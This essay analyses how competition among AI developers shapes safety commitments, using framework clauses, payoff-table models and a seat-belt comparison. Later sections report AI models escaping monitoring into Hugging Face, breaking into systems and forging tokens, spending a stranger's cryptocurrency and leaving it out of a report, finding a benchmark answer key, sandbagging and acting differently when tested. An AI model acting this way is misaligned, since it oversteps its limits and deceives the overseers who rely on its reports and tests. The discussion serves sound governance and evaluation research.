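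Google DeepMind published its first *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. By September, it had replaced this statement about its own adoption with one about results. The new wording said that certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

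The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), keeps that sentence. Under its rules, Google also considers rivals' models when deciding whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also treat its protection of the model files as adequate if it matches what others do for similar models. Unlike OpenAI's clause, neither passage requires the developer to be more careful than its rivals. Google makes these comparisons itself, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

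Anthropic made the largest change. In its original 2023 policy, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

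Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

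For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for developers, and it expects to meet both. The two differ more for AI that could help a well-funded team invent new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make such models hard for even that kind of team to steal or trick into helping, but its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats.

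The policy also has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to.
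- If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover the most dangerous situation in the race model, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the commitments, but it does not promise to.

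Supporters and critics of the rewrite disagree about whether the old promises were worth keeping. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the change abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

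The clauses are good evidence that three leading developers consider their rivals when they decide how careful to be. Anthropic's two lists come closest to confirming that competition makes developers less careful than they want to be, because they show how much more the company thinks is needed than it will promise to do alone. But Anthropic wrote both lists, and a company gives up nothing by recommending standards it has not promised to meet.

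A developer can have a competitor clause without having cut its safety work. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A developer might also adopt a clause without being worried about losing sales. If people can already get a dangerous ability from another company's model, withholding it protects hardly anyone, even if the developer cares nothing about market share. A company that wanted to spend less on safety for reasons unrelated to competition could also use its clause as an excuse.

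Clauses that let developers relax their safeguards after a rival's careless release might make a race to the bottom more likely. A single such release could give both OpenAI and Google grounds to relax theirs. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's would limit how far it relaxed them, but if the rival cut further, OpenAI could too. Its condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase is a stronger limit, but OpenAI decides for itself whether that condition holds.

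### How developers have behaved

There is some evidence that developers have shortened their testing. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly cut its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's framework from the same month requires automated tests for every model it covers, but an internal group decides whether to add slower investigations, such as expert consultation or laboratory studies. This fits the idea that competition makes developers less careful. However, a company with many models to release would want quicker tests even without rivals, and automated tests may work well enough for some dangers.

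More recently, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Developers have also relaxed their limits on military use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these bans and joined two competitors, xAI and Mistral, in seeking defence work. Companies would follow one another like this in a race to the bottom, but also if governments started offering more contracts. Whether military work makes AI less safe is a separate question.

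Carelessness can have causes other than competition. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If that is the whole explanation, OpenAI might have made the same mistake without any rivals.

OpenAI's response to the breach is the best evidence against the claim. Without any agreement with its rivals, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for caution. Early evidence suggested that the company's coming Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which the framework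 requires safeguards during development as well as before release. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and Constantin reports that it adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed. OpenAI now requires it for an important stage of training its most capable models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to improve its own models.

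OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause had a competitive downside, and argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI also credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

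Anthropic did not match the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement a few weeks later that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Both companies were slowing some releases at the time, but neither was stopping. So one developer was willing to accept a disadvantage alone for a short time, but its main rival did not follow.

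Competition alone cannot explain why companies in the same race differ so widely in how careful they are. In the July 2026 index, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has led on regulating AI safety. Meta rose from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

None of the three companies that failed is among the developers of the strongest models. If pressure were greatest between closely matched leaders, as Dafoe argues, the leaders should be doing worst. The pattern looks more like the version of the race model in which teams know only their own skill and the weaker ones take the most risks. Or smaller companies may have less money to spend on safety.

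## When does each developer gain from cooperating?

Competitive pressure can explain why a developer cuts its safety work, but not whether it would keep that work up if its rivals kept up theirs. Askell and colleagues examined this with a payoff table, which lists what each combination of choices is worth to a developer. The simplest version has two developers, each of which either cooperates or cuts its safety work.

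| | The rival cooperates | The rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cooperates | a | b |
| The developer cuts safety | c | d |

Each letter stands for the total value the developer expects from that outcome, taking into account profits, reputation and the chance of a disaster. The case for cooperation assumes that developers prefer everyone being careful to no one being careful, which means that *a* is larger than *d*.

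That alone does not make cooperating worthwhile, because a developer has to choose before it knows what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating pays when:

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is the average result of cooperating, and the right side is the average result of cutting safety. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, but invented numbers show how the answer can change.

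| Situation | a | b | c | d | Value of cooperating | Value of cutting | Cooperating pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone corner-cutter gets ahead | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3p | 3p + 1 | never |
| Buyers punish a lone corner-cutter | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3p | p + 1 | p is above 1/2 |
| Being the only careful one also costs less | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5p + 0.5 | p + 1 | p is above 1/3 |

If a developer gets ahead by being the only one to cut safety, each developer's payoff is exactly 1 higher from cutting safety than from cooperating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut safety and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to cooperate do not solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that its rival would keep its own.

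If buyers punish a lone corner-cutter, *c* falls to 2. A developer now prefers to be careful when its rival is careful, but still prefers to cut corners when its rival does. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. The trust threshold is the probability of the rival cooperating above which a developer does better by cooperating too. Here it is one half. The outcome is stable whether both developers are careful or both are careless, so two developers that would much rather be careful can still end up careless because neither trusts the other enough. If a lone careful developer also loses less, so that *b* rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third.

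### Five ways to make cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, and each changes one quantity in the inequality:

- High trust raises *p*. A developer can earn trust by letting others see what it spends on safety.
- Shared upside raises *a*, for example if good standards prevent accidents that would hurt every company's sales.
- Low exposure raises *b*, so that a careful developer loses less when its rival is careless.
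- Low advantage lowers *c*. A company that departs from the standard for USB connectors gains little, because its product will not fit most devices.
- Shared downside lowers *d*, for instance if one company's accident would turn the public against the whole industry.

In an assurance game, the trust threshold is (d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c)). If d − b and a − c are both 1, the threshold is one half. Raising *a* or lowering *c* by 1 reduces it to one third, as does raising *b* or lowering *d* by only 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most urgent task is to get *c* below *a*. Until then, a developer does better by not cooperating, however much it trusts the others and even if careful developers are protected from most of their losses.

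Suppose *c* is still 4, but two careless developers would probably cause a catastrophe, so *d* falls to −1, below *b*. Each developer now wants to be careful only if the other is not, and cooperating is the better choice only when *p* is below one half. Askell and colleagues call this an anti-coordination game. More trust makes a developer less careful in such a game, because it can count on its rival to prevent a catastrophe.

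A European Union rule on lead is a real example of low exposure. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell their products in the EU. As OpenAI points out, a maker that switched had little to fear from one that did not. But the rule also lowered *c*, because a maker that kept using lead lost its EU sales. The rule had both effects because it was law, whereas a voluntary promise would have left careful makers exposed to any competitor that found lead cheaper.

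A similar rule for AI might keep a model off the market until it had passed agreed tests. This would protect a careful developer from losing customers to a careless one, but not from a rival that used an untested model internally to speed up its own research. Competitor clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards allow it to move from *b* to *d*, but they do not improve *b*.

Buyers alone probably would not push *c* down far enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing companies build products with it. Competition generally leads the companies that build products to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of a safer model. A developer that sells access to its models is in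 the provider's position, although many developers also sell products of their own.

### Repeated play and hidden cheating

The table describes a single choice, but developers release new models repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that repetition makes cooperation easier, because a developer that cuts back on safety can expect its rival to retaliate later.

Suppose each developer in the earlier prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the other cuts safety, then cuts safety forever. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first round, since it gets 4 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later round, since it gets 1 instead of 3. If the chance of another round is always above one in three, the expected losses are larger than the gain, so each developer does better by cooperating.

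If developers retaliate forever, one misunderstanding could end cooperation for good, so Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness. They also warn that if AI progresses very fast, the race may be more like a single round. A developer that expects to win outright with its next model has little reason to fear retaliation.

An experiment offers some evidence that people respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race for at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more right away, but it raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. In their planned tests, the researchers found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions, and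 no link between unsafe choices and people's general attitude to risk. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. These findings are tentative because the researchers had not planned to test for them, and the players endangered only themselves.

Economists have also studied when the threat of a future race could keep firms careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to top speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

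Whether each developer gains from cooperating depends on how high the risk is. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the top development speed, α the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), each firm earns more when both race than when both stay level with safety, so they do not stay level.
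- If the risk is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and staying level with safety are stable, but the firms earn more by staying level.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then races, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along. It would have earned more if both firms had slowed down for good.

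The middle range is like an assurance game, but at low risk *d* is larger than *a*, so the firms have no shared interest in slowing down. The public might still be much better off if the firms slowed down, because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Companies that think the risk is low may therefore understand their interests correctly and still reject an agreement.

Cheating is harder to deter if rivals cannot see it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn about each other's progress only when a new model goes on sale. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly goes at top speed gains a lead equal to three months of work at that speed before its rival can respond. When the risk is in the middle range and never gets too high, the firms can stay level with safety only if the delay is short enough. Evaluators inside each company could shorten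 the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

### More than two developers

With several rivals, a developer may need to trust all of them. Suppose it has five rivals, and cooperating pays only if the chance that all five cooperate is above one half. If each has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is 59 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it falls to 33 percent. Real companies would influence each other. An agreement might also survive if one small company stayed out, but its members would find it much harder to ignore a company close to the lead.

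In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three companies during the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent.

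Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other results depend on them, so these numbers are not forecasts. The comparison between one careful company and a common rule is more useful. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. This helps explain why *b* can be so unattractive, because a lone careful developer gives up some of its chance of winning but still faces much of the danger.

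Young (2025) argues in *Who's Driving?* that having many participants could also help, because each one that shares its safety work makes the common pool more valuable to the others. This raises *a* in the table. Young gives conditions under which cooperation could last even with audits that miss a fifth of violations. But the proof is only a sketch and relies on a theorem that assumes all participants can see what the others do, so it does not establish that imperfect audits would be enough.

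### Leaders and followers

The table also gives both developers the same payoffs, although a leader and a follower have different things to lose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a deal between them. The players are states, but much of the reasoning could apply to companies. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, and in return the follower does no research of its own. The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first, the follower gets useful technology for free, and both face fewer accidents because only the leader is trying out new technology. If either breaks the deal, both can go back to racing.

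Whether both developers accept the deal depends on the gap between them. In one example, a developer that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI. Losing the race is four times as bad as winning it is good. If the follower is one discovery behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race because it will probably win anyway. Both accept the deal only when the gap is exactly two discoveries, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

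Other assumptions give different results. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind will give up even without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, the two players race no matter how large the gap is. A high cost of losing can encourage the leader to cooperate. When Stafford and Trager reduce that cost in their example to equal the gain from winning, the leader refuses the deal at every gap size because it no longer fears losing enough to share its technology.

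Paying the follower to stop racing can fail where sharing technology works. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it will have no reason to keep paying. A follower that expects this will start racing before the payments end, and a leader that expects that will stop paying earlier, so the deal may never begin. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the follower can still threaten to race. Stafford and Trager found that a technology-sharing deal can sometimes last even if the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research, particularly when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be severe.

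A company that took this deal would be giving up the race, which is much more than agreeing to test its models or guard its files. But a leader and a follower would also have different trust thresholds for a more modest agreement. These thresholds would shift as the gap between the companies changed, so an agreement that suits both now might not suit them a year later.

### Sharing the winner's profits

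Developers could also agree to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, each developer promises to give a significant share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack added such a promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Since the winner keeps less and the loser benefits from the donations, *c* falls and *b* rises.

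Suppose two developers know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Each values its rival's success half as much as its own, so enmity is 0.5. Without a windfall clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose both pledge half of the prize, and each thinks a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to it. If the leader wins safely, the prize is worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 to the leader and 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 to the follower. The difference of 0.25 is about 28 percent of the leader's 0.9, so enmity has in effect fallen from 0.5 to 0.28. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to 0.72 and still win. Even after the donation, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, because a disaster is much less likely. The follower's rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

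Bova and colleagues found that developers generally have more to gain from a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous. In one case with two developers, they benefit from pledging even the whole prize if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. This is a demanding condition for a company with shareholders. If a donated dollar is worth nothing to the developers, the pledge reduces the winner's and the loser's payoffs in the same proportion, and nobody becomes more careful.

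In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one to make the promise. A leader that learns how far ahead it is would usually still prefer the clause to no clause, though it might want a weaker one. Developers would also have to believe that the winner would pay, and a company that has won might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it and keep the money.

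### Do developers want to cooperate at all?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, denies that the race is a coordination failure, arguing that too many people in AI do not want to slow down (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, 80,000 Hours interview, July 2025). Some do not believe in the risks, and others may accept them for a chance to build the most successful business ever. If Anthropic dropped out, he says, its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He expects that even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly.

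This argument can be shown in the payoff table by changing the rival's payoffs. A developer that sees no danger gains little from everyone being careful and still has to pay for its own safety work, so its *d* may be larger than its *a*. It would not cooperate even if it trusted its rivals completely. A careful developer that knows this should set *p* close to zero. If its own *b* is 0 and its *d* is 1, the careful developer does better by cutting safety too.

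The September 2026 calls for slower development suggest that more developers may want to cooperate than Karnofsky thought, though such statements are easy to make and Zuckerberg disagreed. Karnofsky also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through marriage to one of its founders, and makes the argument partly to defend working there.

The objection is stronger against slowing down than against sharing safety practices. Karnofsky thinks companies can find safety measures that are cheap enough for rivals to adopt. A developer saves little by skipping a cheap measure, so *c* is not much higher than *a*, and modest pressure from customers could make up the difference. But Karnofsky thinks getting the risk down to a low level requires government policy, with everyone following the same rules. A developer would then not have to rely on its rivals' goodwill.

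Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common belief that coordination is extremely hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and they are rich, powerful and clever. Grace asks what would stop them if they decided to pause together, and why they couldn't win over the other people they needed and work out how to check that everyone complied. Grace also asks why China's leader should be impossible to persuade, since AI could endanger China too.

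If the four leaders are in an assurance game, Grace may well be right. Each would want to keep a promise to pause as long as the others did, so talking could raise *p* above the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by breaking the promise, so they would first have to lower *c*, for instance with inspections that catch cheating quickly. Verification may decide whether they can cooperate at all, though Grace treats it as a problem that such capable people could surely solve. Even a leader who sincerely wants to pause might refuse if a rival could secretly build up a large lead.

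Later in September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. This supports Grace's view that rivals can reach agreements, at least with a government's help. But Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit speed, so a company still gains just as much by going faster.

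## How well does the seat belt comparison fit AI?

Developers gain from an agreement on safety only if the practices in it make AI safer. Before any federal law required seat belts, Ford's study of real crashes had shown that they made people safer. No AI safety practice has comparable evidence behind it, and AI lacks other features that made belts easy to standardise.

| | Seat belts | AI safety practices |
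|---|---|---|
| Who gains protection | Mainly the wearer | Customers, the developer and the public |
| Cost | About $25 a car for five belts in 1956 | From routine computer security to data centres costing tens of billions of dollars |
| Evidence that it works | Comparisons of many real crashes | Some for security, very little for controlling a model's goals |
| What an outsider can see | Whether a car has belts | Little without access to the company |
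| How failures teach | Many similar crashes every year | Small incidents, but no past catastrophe to study |
| Undoing a failure | The maker can recall the car | Nobody can recall a copied model file |
| What the first mover wins | Little | Disputed, possibly a decisive lead |

A seat belt protects its wearer even if no other car has one, but even the most careful AI developer can't protect its customers from some risks that other developers create. If a thief steals another company's model that can help design a weapon, those customers are in as much danger as everyone else. One company staying out therefore weakens an AI agreement far more than it would weaken a seat belt rule.

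Other AI harms also fall mainly on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, gives the example of AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

People could easily see whether a car had seat belts, but it was harder to tell whether the belts worked, and many failed when Consumers Union tested them in 1956. With AI, outsiders have trouble telling both whether a developer has safety measures in place and whether they work.

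People can learn quickly from small AI failures if someone outside the company notices them. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced the July 2026 breach days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. If the models had attacked only OpenAI's network, the public might never have learned of it. Incidents of this size are also a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened.

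A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but even that is disruptive. Bengio and colleagues note that products in healthcare, finance and education rely on the same few models, so one fault can affect them all at once, and that repairing a model after release interrupts the work of everyone who depends on it.

People disagree about how much the first developer to build very powerful AI would win. In *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk* (Rose, 2019), a forum discussion, one reader argued that whoever builds a safe and sufficiently powerful system wins, because it could control or buy out the other projects. Rose replied by quoting an interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a smaller advantage because slightly weaker systems would already be in use. Developers can accept more delays for safety if Christiano is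 right than if the reader is, in which case almost any delay could lose them the race.

### Securing model files

RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model files on a five-level scale. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal gangs, and level 5 is supposed to stop the most capable governments. Much of the work at the lower levels is ordinary computer security, such as installing updates promptly and limiting who can access the files. This is the closest AI comes to having a seat belt, because engineers already know a good deal about what to do.

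Developers have not got very far up the scale. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times story that Faisal (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. At that level, they cannot reliably keep out skilled government hackers. *Security*, an earlier talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, included a guess that most developers were between levels 2 and 3, and noted that none of this is public.

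Level 5 security would cost far more than a $5 seat belt. Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale data centres at this level would need tens of billions of dollars and help from several government agencies. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the attackers Level 5 is meant to stop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since set out a design for such a facility, but it is only for running finished models and is still far from being a working building.

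Developers have a selfish reason to guard their files, which are their most valuable property. Nevo argues that this reason is too weak, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign government hid a flaw in a model to exploit in a war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

Security also differs from seat belts because a fixed standard would soon be out of date, as thieves learn and AI helps them. A belt design that worked in 1959 still works because the physics of a crash never changes.

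Thieves can also get much of a model's ability without touching its files, so better file security would not stop them. In distillation, a company asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American security agencies say that six Chinese companies did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

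Inspectors can check an AI company's security, which outsiders cannot see, and can test it further by trying to break in. Such attempts are probably the nearest thing AI has to a crash test. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) include both inspections and government break-in tests in the strictest of their proposals. They expect self-regulation to achieve only a low level of security, because companies would adopt measures unevenly.

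### Testing for dangerous abilities

A test of what a model can do is more like a crash test than a seat belt. It may reveal a danger, but nobody is safer until the developer acts on the result, as several developers did in 2025. They could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues.

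Tests of AI models are much less reliable than crash tests. Bengio and colleagues describe models that find the right answer to multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. In experiments, other models have scored below their real ability, a behaviour that researchers call sandbagging. A model with good scores can also have problems that appear only in use. When researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

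A model may even work out which test it is taking. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Evaluation Differential* to ask which safety conclusions a test can still support.

Their answer is fairly encouraging for tests of ability. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, at least under the test's conditions, but a model that fails the test may still have the ability. An agreement could allow for this by requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule the danger out, much as happened in 2025. Developers with weak tests might then have to pay for safeguards they don't need, which would give them a reason to pay for better tests.

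### Ensuring that a model has the intended goals

Nobody has a proven way to ensure that a model has the goals its developer intended. Bengio and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for something measurable, such as predicting the next word, that only partly matches what the developer wants. Researchers also cannot reliably quantify the chance of harmful behaviour, which engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to do.

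In recent incidents, models have pursued their tasks in ways that nobody asked for. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, describes OpenAI models that were asked to look up public data but broke into live systems, forged access tokens and took non-public records. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

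Testing for bad goals is harder than testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Seat belt tests don't have this problem, because a seat belt can't detect that it is being tested.

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the pair correctly 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, and all three companies have released stronger models since. But the study asked the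 models directly, so the results do not show how often models consider whether they are being tested without being prompted, or how often they act on it.

Other evidence suggests that models do behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Training against scheming made models act covertly less often, but it also made them more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed that awareness, covert behaviour increased. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

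An invented example from the same paper shows how badly this could mislead a regulator. In it, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests and passes because the agreed limit is 10 percent. But if being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25 percent of real use.

To find out whether a model behaves worse when a task doesn't look like a test, testers have to compare its behavior on tests with its behavior on tasks it cannot distinguish from real work. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference, and neither would averaging the two sets of results. If half of the tasks look like tests and half look like real work, a model that behaves well on every task in the first half and none in the second scores 50 percent overall, and so does a model that behaves well half the time on both.

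Developers could still agree on what to try, such as monitoring models in use or running the best available tests, but they could not honestly certify the result.

### Rival readings of the car comparison

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED that buyers will reward safer AI, just as car buyers respond to crash tests. If she is right, developers have less need for an agreement, because each would be careful in order to win customers. A Fortune profile of Anthropic makes a similar connection under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Anthropic has done well with business customers, but it also sells some of the most capable models, so its success is weak evidence that they are paying for safety.

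Airlines found that talking about safety can frighten customers. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s, during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. After a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988, the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe", according to a security expert cited in Fortune (2026). Passengers care a great deal about not crashing, so customer demand for safety does not always lead companies to compete on it openly.

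Crash tests got round this problem because someone other than the car makers ran them and published comparable results. AI buyers would need similar tests, which would have to measure danger to other people as well as to the buyers. Until such tests exist, the market will probably reward reliability and protection of customers' data more than precautions against catastrophe.

Agreement among developers matters more in Christiano's reading. Rose had asked what use it would be to start a company that makes safer cars if few people bought them. Christiano replied in March 2019 that consumers care somewhat about safety, that legislators may regulate if the harm falls mostly on others, and that the few leading developers might all invest in safety if it were cheap enough and the moral case clear enough. But however much people care about safety, they can't drive safe cars if nobody knows how to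 build them. Success therefore depends on making safety easy as well as on regulation and social pressure.

Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, probably the essay that Christiano linked to, roughly estimates that society has a good chance of coping if safe AI is 10 percent less efficient than unsafe AI, but probably could not cope with a tenfold gap. With a gap that large, people who used unsafe AI could multiply their share of the world's wealth and influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a few holdouts would matter.

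OpenAI's new monitoring, which needs about 20 percent more computing power, is much closer to the manageable end. But monitoring alone does not make a model safe, and nobody knows how large the full gap would be for a method that does not exist yet. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why research that reduces the resources needed for safety also makes agreement easier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the comparison. Dario Amodei told Congress that near-future AI models would be like cars or aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill if people design them badly or misuse them. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page that accompanies the book, Yudkowsky and Soares call Amodei's comparison "disingenuous" from someone who puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10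 to 25 percent.

The size of the risk changes what counts as success. A seat belt that prevents half of deaths works very well, but a practice that halved the risk Amodei estimates would still leave a 5 to 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe, which no regulator would accept from a car. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that any team could build a superintelligence safely with anything like current methods. If they are right, developers have no effective safety measure to adopt, and the only useful agreement is one not to build superintelligence.

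Their objection is weaker against the narrower claim that rivals can all adopt a precaution without any of them falling behind. That claim is about incentives, so it can be true even of a precaution that removes only a small part of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares also supply some evidence that developers need to adopt precautions together. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both companies are still among the largest in their industries. Customers did not punish them enough to make carelessness unprofitable.

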